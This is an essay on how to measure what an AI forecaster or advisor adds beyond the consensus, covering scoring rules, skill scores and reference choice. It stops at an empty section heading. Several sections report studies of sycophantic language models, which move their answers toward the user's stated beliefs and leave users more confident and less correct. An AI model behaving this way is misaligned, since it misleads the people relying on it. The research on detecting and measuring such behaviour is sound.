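# Measuring what an AI advisor adds beyond restating the prevailing view

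## What advice can add to what is already believed

An AI advisor is a program, now usually a large language model, that gives a person or another program an opinion to act on, such as how likely a company is to miss its earnings forecast, whether a patient has a disease, or whether a bill will pass this year. On most such questions, someone already has an opinion. Traders have set a price, analysts have published estimates, or the person asking has a hunch. Anyone who already knows the existing opinion learns nothing from an advisor that repeats it, even though the advice will be right about as often as that opinion is and will probably please the people who hold it.

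To measure what an advisor adds, an evaluator needs a reference forecast, which is a probability to compare the advice with. Often it expresses the consensus, meaning the view that most informed people or models hold at a stated time. An evaluation can then reward accuracy (closeness to what happened), agreement (closeness to the consensus) or contribution (the improvement possible from using the advice together with the reference instead of the reference alone). In meteorology, Murphy (1993) made a related distinction in *What is a good forecast?* between the quality of forecasts, which is their match with the weather that followed, and their value, which is the incremental benefit to people who use them to make decisions.

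When the consensus is good, agreement with it and accuracy tend to rise together, so they are easy to confuse, but agreement can also rise while accuracy falls. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) tested language models on forecasting companies' earnings per share. Anchoring the models to the analysts' consensus raised the share of forecasts inside the analysts' own range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also raised the error against the earnings the companies then reported. Checking the models only against the analysts would have made this look like an improvement.

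### Scoring a probability

A forecast on a yes/no question is a probability *p*, and the outcome *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on *p* and *y*. Some natural-looking penalties reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, and a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. The expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p*, or 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which is smallest at *p* = 1, so the forecaster does best by reporting 100% instead of 70%.

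Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to hedge or to play the system in this way. Squaring the distance is enough. For a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p*, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero only when the report equals the belief, and the second does not depend on the report. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule as proper when no report has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's true belief. The rule is strictly proper when every other report has a higher expected penalty.

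The Brier score is the average of these squared differences over all the questions. It ranges from 0, when every forecast is certain and right, to 1, when every forecast is certain and wrong. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Brier added the squared differences for the event and for its absence, so scores on his scale are twice as large.) The other common choice is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. A 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event occurs and 1.20 if it does not, and a 0% forecast scores infinity if the event occurs. Both rules are strictly proper. Lower scores are better on both, though some of the literature reverses the sign.

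Calibration is a narrower quality and is easy to achieve. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the questions to which it gives 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give the example of a population in which half the cases have a 90% chance of the event and the other half 10%. A forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but does nothing to distinguish the high-chance cases from the low-chance ones.

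### Four advisors

Suppose the consensus forecast is 70% on each of 100 questions, which fall into two groups of 50. The event happens 45 times in the first group and 25 times in the second, and these are also the long-run frequencies, so the difference isn't due to luck. The consensus is calibrated, because 70 events happen in all, but it doesn't distinguish the two groups.

Advisor A repeats 70% every time. Advisor B can tell the groups apart and gives 90% for the first and 50% for the second. Advisor C tells them apart just as well but gives the wrong numbers, 60% and 20%. Advisor D contradicts the consensus by always giving 30%.

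| Advisor | First 50 questions | Other 50 questions | Average distance from consensus | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| B | 90% | 50% | 20 points | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| C | 60% | 20% | 30 points | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| D | 30% | 30% | 40 points | 0.37 | 0.95 |

C's Brier score is 0.26. In the first group, the 45 events add 0.16 each and the 5 non-events add 0.36 each, for a total of 9. In the second group, the 25 events add 0.64 each and the 25 non-events add 0.04 each, for a total of 17. The two totals sum to 26, which is divided by the 100 questions to give the score.

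An evaluator who rewards agreement will rank A first, while one who rewards accuracy will rank B first and A second. Both will rank C below A, although C found a real difference between the questions and A found nothing.

The score is not malfunctioning here, since anyone who took C's numbers at face value really would do worse than with A's. It adds up separate things. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score splits into three terms:

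$$\text{expected score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}.$$

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution measures how far the event's actual frequency varies with what the forecaster says. When C gives 60%, the event happens 90% of the time, and when C gives 20%, it happens half the time. Both frequencies are 0.2 from the average of 0.7, so C's resolution is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, and B's is the same. The reliability term measures the gap between the stated numbers and those frequencies, so despite its name, a large value is bad. B has no gap. C is 0.3 too low in both groups, which adds 0.3 squared, or 0.09, to its score. C's score is therefore 0.21 − 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.26. D has no resolution and a gap of 0.4, so its score is 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37.

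Anyone who has seen C's track record could correct the reliability term by reading 60% as 90% and 20% as 50%, but A's answers have no pattern that would make such a correction possible.

### Contribution

These repairs suggest how to define contribution. Give an ideal user the reference and let them make the best possible forecast from it. Then give them the advice as well and let them do their best again. The contribution is the improvement in expected score from the first forecast to the second. Write *R* for the reference, *V* for the advice, *Y* for the outcome and *S* for a proper score. Since lower scores are better, the improvement is

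$$\text{contribution} = \min_f \mathbb{E}[S(f(R),Y)] - \min_g \mathbb{E}[S(g(R,V),Y)],$$

where *f* and *g* range over all the ways of turning the available information into a probability. Under the Brier score B and C each contribute 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04, and A and D contribute nothing. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use the same difference, with a person's own knowledge in the place of the reference, and call it the marginal value of the AI's information.

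Contribution can't be negative under ideal use and averaged over the long run, because *g* can always ignore the advice and do whatever *f* did. With a finite record, however, an analyst has to estimate *g*, and the contribution measured on fresh questions can easily come out below zero. Real users can also do worse with the advice than without it. Amin and colleagues prove that, for a family of losses that includes the squared and the log loss, the realised gain equals the marginal value minus a penalty for misuse. A person who drops the consensus and adopts C's numbers unchanged sees their loss rise from 0.21 to 0.26, which reflects a contribution of 0.04 minus a penalty of 0.09.

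Language models can mishandle a reference too. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) looked at the best overall language-model forecaster in a 2024 study on the benchmark ForecastBench. On questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, the model had the market price in its prompt and got a Brier score of 0.109, where lower is better. Copying the price would have scored 0.096.

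Advice that an advisor computes from the reference contributes exactly zero. If *V* is a function of *R*, then any forecast made from both is a forecast made from *R* alone, and *f* could already have made it. This covers A, who copies, and D, whose 30% is 100% minus the consensus. The same is true of an advisor that shifts every market price towards 50%, or one that adds random noise to sound independent.

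Practitioners may find this definition too strict, because the best forecast from the reference alone includes any recalibration of the reference. Suppose a crowd's estimates are always too moderate, and an advisor only makes them more extreme by the right amount. Under this definition the advisor contributes nothing, even though people who took the crowd's estimates at face value would gain from the correction. That seems right as a measure of new information, but it shouldn't decide whether to keep using the advisor.

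### What the log score measures

Under the log score, contribution turns into a standard quantity of information theory. The best forecast from any body of information is the conditional probability of the event given that information, and its expected log score is the conditional entropy, written *H*, which measures the uncertainty that remains. Hence

$$\text{contribution} = H(Y \mid R) - H(Y \mid R,V) = I(Y;V \mid R).$$

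The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between advice and outcome given the reference, which measures how much the advice reduces uncertainty about the outcome for someone who already has the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In the example, the uncertainty falls from 0.61 to 0.51, so B and C each add about 0.10 nats per question.

In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) trace this way of valuing information, as the best loss without it minus the best loss with it, to the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1962. They also prove that the log score is in a sense the only choice for questions with three or more possible answers. They require that merging answers the advice does nothing to tell apart must not increase its measured benefit. Only mutual information, which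 is the benefit measured with the log score, meets this requirement, up to a change of units. For yes/no questions, a whole family of measures meets it, including the Brier version. The evaluator therefore has to choose a score for yes/no questions, and 0.04 on the Brier scale and 0.10 nats on the log scale are equally legitimate descriptions of what B adds.

The same difference can be measured in money or any other payoff, and there the answer can change more drastically. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a signal as the best payoff from existing decisions plus the signal, minus the best payoff from those decisions alone. In the paper's example, getting caught in the rain without an umbrella means a loss of 100, and carrying one on a dry day means a loss of 50. Taking the umbrella is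 therefore better whenever the chance of rain exceeds one third. If the event in the four-advisor example is rain, the consensus of 70% already justifies taking the umbrella, and so do B's 90% and B's 50%. B's information is therefore worth nothing for this decision, even though a strictly proper score detects it.

### Disagreement, and who is listening

An evaluator should not reward distance from the consensus in itself, because D is the furthest from it of the four and has nothing to offer. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) gives the condition under the Brier score: a model's disagreement is useful when it systematically corrects the errors of the outside forecast. C meets this condition because, although it is always below the consensus, it is only 10 points below where the consensus is too low and 50 points below where the consensus is too high. Even a simple average of C and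 the consensus, with no recalibration, gives 65% and 45% and a Brier score of 0.2025, slightly better than the consensus alone. Averaging D with the consensus gives 50% everywhere and a score of 0.25.

Something like C's position occurs in practice. Alur and colleagues, at the investment firm Bridgewater, tested their forecasting system on 1,610 questions drawn from liquid prediction markets. The system was less accurate than the market price, with a Brier score of 0.1258 against 0.1106, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market price alone.

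An unusual pattern of errors is weaker evidence that an advisor adds something to the prevailing view. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared several models with market prices and measured the correlation between the size of each model's errors and the size of the market's. Intellect-3 had the lowest correlation, 0.19, but still did poorly on toss-up questions (those priced within ten points of 50%), where the models as a group were most competitive with the market.

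All of these figures depend on what the listener has already learned. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) gave the same current market data to two statistical models that predict company earnings. Across 58,807 company-quarters, the data cut squared error by 0.60% for a limited model and by 0.14% for a richer model that had already extracted more from the public record. Amin and colleagues describe a medical example in which an AI reads the same X-ray as the radiologist. Its reading may be worth a good deal to a non-expert but close to nothing to the radiologist.

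When advice overlaps very little with the reference, it can also be worth more alongside the reference than on its own. In another of their examples, a disease affects one patient in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases with a 1% false-alarm rate, using independent evidence. A flag from either one, considered alone, raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, too low to justify treatment that requires a confident diagnosis. Flags from both raise it to 83.1%.

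Restating the consensus can therefore help someone who has never seen it. If they would have answered 50% to all 100 questions, they score 0.25 alone and 0.21 by adopting A's answers. A adds nothing relative to the consensus, but this person's gain is measured against their own earlier answers. The strict definition attributes even this gain to recalibration, because the best way to recalibrate a constant 50% is to change it to 70%. If the consensus varied from question to question, as real ones do, A's answers could also give this person information in the strict sense.

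## Why evaluators give credit for agreement

Scoring an advisor requires data on outcomes, which many people who judge advice never see. A client rates a financial plan years before anyone knows how it turned out, and a patient rarely learns what the other treatment would have done. These people can still compare the advice with their own opinion. If that opinion is probably right, competent advisors will agree with it more often than incompetent ones, so agreement is some evidence of competence.

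Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, built a laboratory experiment on a simple case of this. A computer draws a ball from a jar of seven green balls and three blue ones, and an advisor names the colour. Half of the advisors are perfect and always right. The other half are defective and right only half the time. A perfect advisor says green 70% of the time, because the ball is green that often, while a defective one says green 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an advisor is perfect is

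$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.58 \text{ after green}, \qquad \frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.38 \text{ after blue}.$$

The advisor who says blue gives more useful advice than the one who says green. The evaluator would have guessed green anyway, but hearing blue should raise their estimate of the chance of a blue ball from 30% to 56% and change their guess. A rational evaluator should therefore follow the advice, but also lower their opinion of the advisor who said blue.

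An advisor who cares about its reputation will notice this. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) applies the idea to news. Readers who are unsure of an outlet's quality take a report that fits their expectations as a sign of quality, so outlets slant their reports towards what readers already believe. The slant shrinks when readers get independent evidence of what happened. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins similarly conclude that employees competing for promotion agree too much when their supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives later. The jar example shows why the strength of the opinion matters. With six green balls instead of seven, the two ratings are 0.55 and 0.44, so contradicting the likely answer lowers the advisor's rating less.

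The calculation makes unbroken agreement look impressive because it leaves out advisors who copy. Suppose an advisor says green in ten consecutive rounds, with a fresh draw each time, and the evaluator never sees a ball. Each report multiplies the odds that the advisor is perfect rather than defective by 1.4, so after ten the evaluator is 97% sure the advisor is perfect. Yet a perfect advisor would say green ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. If the evaluator had started by giving equal chances to a perfect advisor, a defective one and one that always says green, they would now be 97% sure that the advisor always says green.

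### Yes men

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, found an incentive to conform in firms that pay workers according to a supervisor's subjective judgement. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* gives a simple version of the model. A boss wants to know some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can estimate it more accurately by working harder. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can motivate him only by paying him more the closer his estimate comes to hers.

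Suppose the employee's pay falls with the squared distance between his estimate and his boss's. He should then report his best guess of her estimate. As long as he knows only that her estimate equals the true number plus random error, that guess is also his best guess of the truth, so he has reason to report honestly. If he gets any hint of her opinion, the two guesses differ, because he learns more about her estimate than about the truth. Once he knows her estimate exactly, he can repeat it and receive full pay without doing any work.

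In Prendergast's account, the pressure to conform comes from the firm's need to make people work, and a firm may do best to give up incentive contracts so that its workers stay honest. The blog post objects that a boss in this model should hide her opinion until the last possible moment, whereas real bosses with yes men usually announce theirs. It suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them by how well their subordinates agree with them. People who consult an AI advisor often announce their opinion too, by including it in the question.

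Advisers can also have an incentive to disagree. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, show that when only the adviser knows how accurate his information is, he may defy an instruction to look able. An evaluator who treats defiance as a sign of talent encourages advice like Advisor D's, which contradicted the consensus every time and contributed nothing. Kim and Ryu also show that conforming can be innocent, because an instruction contains information that a sensible person takes into account even when their own evidence suggests otherwise.

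### Praise for what the listener already knows

People also reward agreement in ordinary conversation. Groups tend to discuss facts that every member knows and neglect facts that only one member knows. *Mutual Enhancement* (Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman, 1999) traces part of this to how members evaluate each other. In three experiments, people thought better of one another when they mentioned shared information. The second experiment found no link between this effect and how much participants liked their partners or thought their opinions were similar, and the third found the effect in pairs talking face to face. The proposed explanation is that hearing a fact from someone else makes it seem more accurate and important, which makes the speaker seem more competent and the listener feel well informed.

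*The Consistency Principle in Interpersonal Communication* (Mojzisch, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2014) identified a flaw in the original design. Participants whose partner mentioned mostly shared facts received a nearly balanced picture of the two options, while those whose partner mentioned mostly unshared facts received mainly facts that went against their own preference. Participants could therefore have rated the second kind of partner poorly for contradicting them rather than for telling them something new.

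In their first experiment, Mojzisch and colleagues had 183 students work on a personnel selection task with a fictitious partner. They independently varied whether the partner's messages contained mostly shared or mostly unshared information, and whether that information mostly supported or mostly opposed the student's preferred candidate. This experiment and two later ones supported the view that people give credit for information that confirms their preference because they judge it to be more important and accurate. Telling raters to ignore agreement and judge only quality may therefore not fix the problem, since they probably think they are already doing that.

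*The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, a review of this research, reports that experts, leaders and others whom the group already considers capable bring up more information that other members don't have. It suggests that they do so because they have less need to improve their image.

The results of the jar experiment are harder to fit into this explanation. Bregolin and colleagues had 307 participants play up to 15 rounds per treatment. In each round, an advisor gave free advice about one draw, and the participant could then buy its advice about a second. The advice usually cost 5 points, and a correct guess earned 500. With seven green balls and one advisor, a Bayesian would buy advice only if the advisor had said green the first time. Participants bought equally often whether the advisor had said green or blue, and their offers didn't differ when they could name a price. About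 half did not change their opinion of the advisor. Participants did use the advice to guess the ball's colour, and followed it more readily when the advisor said green, but they learned almost nothing about the advisor from it.

This is good evidence that people don't follow the Bayesian calculation. It is weaker evidence that they don't reward agreement, because nobody has a personal stake in the colour of a ball. Bregolin and colleagues point to a randomised trial by Schoar and Sun (2024), in which people rated financial advice significantly higher when it matched what they already believed about investing. Perhaps people reward agreement with their own opinions but don't much care whether an advisor agrees with a probability on an instruction sheet.

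### When a chatbot returns the user's own hypothesis

Researchers call a language model sycophantic when its answers follow the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Users seem to like such answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which people rated sycophantic responses as better and were more willing to use them again. Batista and Griffiths themselves studied how such responses affect a user who reasons perfectly well.

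In their model, a user has seen some data $d_0$ and holds a probability $p(h \mid d_0)$ for each hypothesis $h$. The user picks one hypothesis, $h^*$, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores $h^*$ and offers an example drawn from the real world. As such examples accumulate, the user's belief settles on the hypothesis that best predicts them, which is the true one if the user is considering it. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws an example $d_1$ from the cases that would occur if $h^*$ were true. The user takes it for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the hypotheses that users might name and the examples they might receive, the new belief is

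$$\mathbb{E}[p(h \mid d_0,d_1)] = \int \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0)\; \mathrm{d}d_1 .$$

The sum over $h^*$ is the same as the sum in the denominator, so they cancel. This leaves the integral of $p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)$, which is $p(h \mid d_0)$, so the average belief has not changed.

Individual beliefs can change even when the average does not. Suppose 100 users each give 60% to hypothesis A and 40% to hypothesis B. Sixty name A and forty name B, and each then receives an example drawn from the hypothesis they named. The example is *x* 90% of the time under A and 10% of the time under B, and otherwise it is *y*. On average, 58 users receive *x* and become 93% sure of A, while 42 receive *y* and become 86% sure of B. The average belief in A is still 60%, but every user is more confident. These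 numbers would be the same whichever hypothesis was true. If a user keeps receiving examples drawn from the hypothesis they first named, they approach certainty in that hypothesis.

The exact cancellation depends on users naming hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 users named their favourite, A, average belief in A would rise to 85%. Either way, once we know which hypothesis the user named, the example gives no information about which hypothesis is true, so it adds nothing to what the user already had.

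Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The experimenters assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot.

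| Chatbot | How it chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Rule disconfirming | To break the participant's hypothesis but fit the true rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction on sequences, but told to validate the participant | 11.8% |
| Rule confirming | To fit both the participant's hypothesis and the true rule | 8.4% |
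| Default | No instruction on sequences | 5.9% |

Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might get 8-10-12 from the confirming chatbot and 2-8-14 from the disconfirming one. The default chatbot's users found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the gap between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14), and the gap between the default and disconfirming ones is significant only in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.043).

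The confidence results are clearer. Between the first and last rounds, average confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default one, a pair of increases that were statistically equivalent in the study's test. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with random sequences. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one. An evaluator who judged the chatbots by how confident users felt afterwards would have preferred the ones that taught users least.

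There are some reasons for caution. Dropout before the final confidence rating was highest in the random-sequence group, at 16.1% against 1.8% in the confirming group, though the groups did not differ significantly in how many people gave a final hypothesis. The task was also abstract and short, with a median completion time of 5.4 minutes. Finally, the confirming chatbot's examples had to fit the true rule, so they were more informative than those in the derivation, and a participant could in principle have noticed that every number was even.

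### Measuring how far a model moves

A researcher can measure sycophancy by asking a model the same question with and without the user's opinion and seeing how far the answer moves. But the opinion may also be evidence that justifies a different answer. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025) therefore adds a third version of the question. The model first gives a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with the opinion of a named third person, and then with the same opinion attributed to the user. Any extra movement in the last version comes from the opinion being the user's.

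They tested six mostly small models on forecasting how conversations would end and on moral and cultural judgements, and measured movement in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). When the models gave a single direct estimate, changing the source from a third person to the user moved Claude Haiku 4.5's estimate by 0.069 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.075. Either shift would take a 50% estimate to about 52%. The same change moved the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2's estimate by 1.163, enough to take 50% to 76%.

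Controlling for the effect of a third person's opinion can change which model ranks as more sycophantic. Compared with no opinion, the user's opinion moved GPT-4o mini by 0.398 and Phi-4 by 0.294. But a third person's opinion alone moved GPT-4o mini by 0.323, so only 0.075 of its shift is specific to the user, compared with 0.201 for Phi-4.

Atwell and colleagues also asked whether moving towards the user's view makes a model's reasoning worse. They elicited each model's prior and its estimates of how likely the evidence was under each answer, calculated the belief that Bayes' rule requires, and compared it with the model's stated belief. When a model had already reacted too strongly to the evidence, moving further towards the user usually increased its error, by 0.097 for GPT-4o mini. When it had reacted too weakly, moving towards the user usually reduced its error, by 0.104 for the same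 model, so sycophancy can accidentally make a model more accurate.

People seldom ask a chatbot for a number, however, and a model can give way to a user through its wording alone. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, had two language models read each prompt and each reply and judge what someone who wrote it would pay for a bet returning $1 if the claim is true. This turns the user's stance into a probability *v* and the reply into a probability *c*. For each claim they then fitted a line,

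$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{v}{1-v} + \text{error},$$

and the Pander Score is the average slope β multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means that the model moves a fifth as far as the user does.

The data cover 18 models, 349 claims and more than 11,000 prompts. Among the flagship models of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 1 in conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol 7, Gemini 3.7 Flash 16 and GLM-5.2 28. If a model has a slope of 0.28, a user whose confidence in a claim goes from 50% to 90% would move the model's answer from 50% to 65%. All the models scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a report, even though the researchers kept only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70.

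The rankings held up when Botas and colleagues changed the judges, but the scores are less reliable. Two models wrote the prompts, and in conversation every advisor scored between 8 and 22 points higher on one model's prompts than on the other's. A score near zero therefore doesn't establish that a model is immune to its user's influence.

### When the user knows something

How far a model should move toward a user's opinion depends on how much new evidence that opinion provides. Suppose the model gives a claim a 30% chance, and a user who is right 80% of the time on such questions says it is true. If the user's evidence is independent of the model's, the odds go from 3:7 to 12:7, and the model's estimate should rise to 63%. If the user has only read the same article as the model, the estimate should stay at 30%. Raising it would count the same evidence twice, a mistake people also make with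 evidence they share with an advisor. Sycophancy is movement beyond what the user's opinion justifies, so measuring it requires some estimate of how much evidence that opinion provides.

BASIL's comparison gives the user's opinion the same weight as a stranger's, and its Bayesian benchmark gives that opinion no weight. Botas and colleagues chose claims on which users are unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and removed prompts that introduced new evidence, so that the right slope would be close to zero. These choices are sensible for public questions but would be wrong when the user is a doctor describing her own patient.

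Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models give way to users as part of a general tendency to use whatever the prompt contains. They gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong option, and varied who made it. The models followed users somewhat more than neutral third parties, but followed apparently credible sources far more than users. Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answers made little difference, which counts against the idea that they were seeking the user's approval.

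The researchers then added questions that the models had first got wrong, with someone suggesting the right answer. Across the mixed set, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, so it barely distinguished between the two. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 is still much the better model by the usual standard, because it adopted the user's suggestion less often. Prompts and other interventions that reduced sycophancy also made models less responsive to good sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). A low sycophancy score may therefore reflect stubbornness, as Botas and colleagues acknowledge for their own measure.

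A low score also doesn't mean that the advisor has anything to add. Advisor A, who answers 70% to every question whatever the user thinks, has a slope of exactly zero. Advisor B, who can tell likely events from toss-ups, has the same slope. The regression behind the Pander Score gives each claim its own intercept α to absorb the model's baseline view. This is the right way to isolate deference, but the intercept would also absorb anything the model adds to the consensus.

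An advisor can also pander and still be informative. If B's answers always shifted by 28% of the shift in the user's stance, anyone who knew the stance could subtract the movement and recover B's original forecasts, much as they could correct C's misplaced numbers. Real models shift less regularly, so some information would be lost. To tell A from B, an evaluator needs outcomes and a reference forecast, and neither BASIL's measure of movement nor the Pander Score uses them.

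## Choosing the reference and recording it in time

How much an advisor seems to add depends on what the evaluator compares it with. Alur and colleagues scored three human references on the same 76 market questions using the Brier score, where lower is better. The median answer in a survey of the general public scored 0.1035, and the market price scored 0.0965. The median answer of a panel of superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, scored 0.0740. An advisor that scored 0.09 would look better than the public and the market but clearly worse than the panel.

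### What each reference can show

The simplest reference is a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. Comparing advice with the base rate shows whether the advisor knows anything specific to this case. The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar. In a tournament for AI systems that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes/no questions resolved "No". A program that gave every question a 20% chance of "Yes" would have had a Brier score of about 0.16, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

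Comparing an advisor with a crowd median shows whether it improves on the group's collective view. The result can change with a different group or a different way of combining the answers. On the full ForecastBench question set that Alur and colleagues used, the median of the public survey scored 0.1450 and the mean of the same answers scored 0.1586. Lower scores are better, so every advisor would have looked better against the mean.

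A liquid market price is usually harder to beat, because traders can profit by acting on news. When Elon Musk announced on 27 June 2025 that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, the market's probability of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%. Comparing advice with the price shows whether the advisor knows something that traders have not yet acted on. But some quoted prices don't come from trading. On Manifold, a play-money market, the question's creator sets the opening price, which is 50% by default. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, looked up the prices of 208 Manifold questions on the dates when various models' training data ended. For the four models with the earliest dates, about a quarter of the questions had no bets yet. To avoid this problem in their own set of market questions, Alur and colleagues excluded markets that were open for less than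 a week or had fewer than 5,000 contracts traded.

A survey of experts can cover questions that no market does, and it shows how the advisor compares with specialists. It is expensive, so evaluators seldom repeat it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, used superforecasts collected in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI systems had kept improving while the human baseline stayed the same. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells forecasting services, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation.

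Old surveys also make contribution harder to measure. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger point out in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters have no questions in common. An evaluator can still estimate which is more accurate by using models that share questions with both, but can't test whether GPT-4.5's answers would have improved the superforecasters' answers.

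The overseer's own prior is the right reference for testing whether the advice taught that overseer anything. But if the overseer knows little, almost any advisor will look valuable against this reference, including one that repeats the market price. An overseer who has just read a persuasive report may also misremember what they believed an hour earlier.

Where nobody has given a probability, an evaluator can average the answers of several other AI models. Comparing the advisor with this average shows whether it offers anything that users couldn't get from any chatbot, but the average may be a bad forecast. Douven asked 15 models for probabilities without letting them search. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training cutoffs, their average had an error score of 0.313. Measured against that average, an advisor that always answered 50% would have appeared to cut the error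 by a fifth.

### How a weak reference creates skill

Recalibrating the reference would remove the credit for always answering 50%, but it can't add missing information, and a single base rate for a mixed set of questions leaves out a lot of it.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet with two small islands on which weather forecasting is impossible. The best anyone can do is learn each island's climate. Suppose the temperature passes some threshold on 90% of days on the first island and 10% of days on the second, and a forecaster always says 90% for the first and 10% for the second. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.09 on each island. An evaluator pools the data, sees that the event happened on half of all days, and uses 50% as the reference, which scores 0.25. The skill score, which is the share of the reference's error that the forecaster removes, is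 then

$$1 - \frac{0.09}{0.25} = 0.64.$$

If the evaluator uses each island's own rate as the reference, the skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.09, or zero. If the reference is the rate pooled across both islands, moving the two climates further apart raises the apparent skill, which reaches 0.96 with rates of 99% and 1%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about the weather.

Pooling also makes real skill harder to see. Suppose a second forecaster finds a way to predict the weather and halves the error on both islands, to 0.045. Measured against the islands' own rates, the second forecaster has a skill score of 0.5 and the first has zero. Against the pooled rate, they score 0.82 and 0.64, so both look good.

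Hamill and Juras found the same inflation in real rainfall forecasts for the United States, using a different measure on which perfect forecasts score 1 and random ones should score 0. The forecasts scored about 0.415 when all locations were pooled, but about 0.28 when Hamill and Juras grouped locations by how often it rained and averaged the groups' scores. The pooled score was higher partly because pooling gave extra weight to wet places, where the forecasts did better.

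The 0.64 can be defended as the correct score relative to the pooled rate. In slides on the same work, Hamill and Juras accept that people can calculate it this way but say they shouldn't, because they will draw the wrong conclusions. The first forecaster's advice would help a listener who knew only the pooled rate, but not one who owned an almanac. The same problem arises when a test of an AI advisor mixes topics. If 5% of the questions about new wars resolve "Yes" and 60% of the questions about incumbents do, a model that has learned only those two numbers will show skill against the overall average.

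The evaluator can fix this in two main ways. One is to calculate skill separately for each group of questions with a similar base rate and then average the results. The other is to redefine the event so that it is about equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the island's own median. Some ForecastBench questions already resemble this second approach, including one on whether the Philippines would have more riots in a month than its own average over the previous year. The base rates should come from earlier data, because rates calculated from the outcomes under evaluation fit those outcomes too well and make real skill look smaller. Hamill and Juras also recommend checking the method by confirming that a forecast with no skill scores zero.

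### A price ten days out of date

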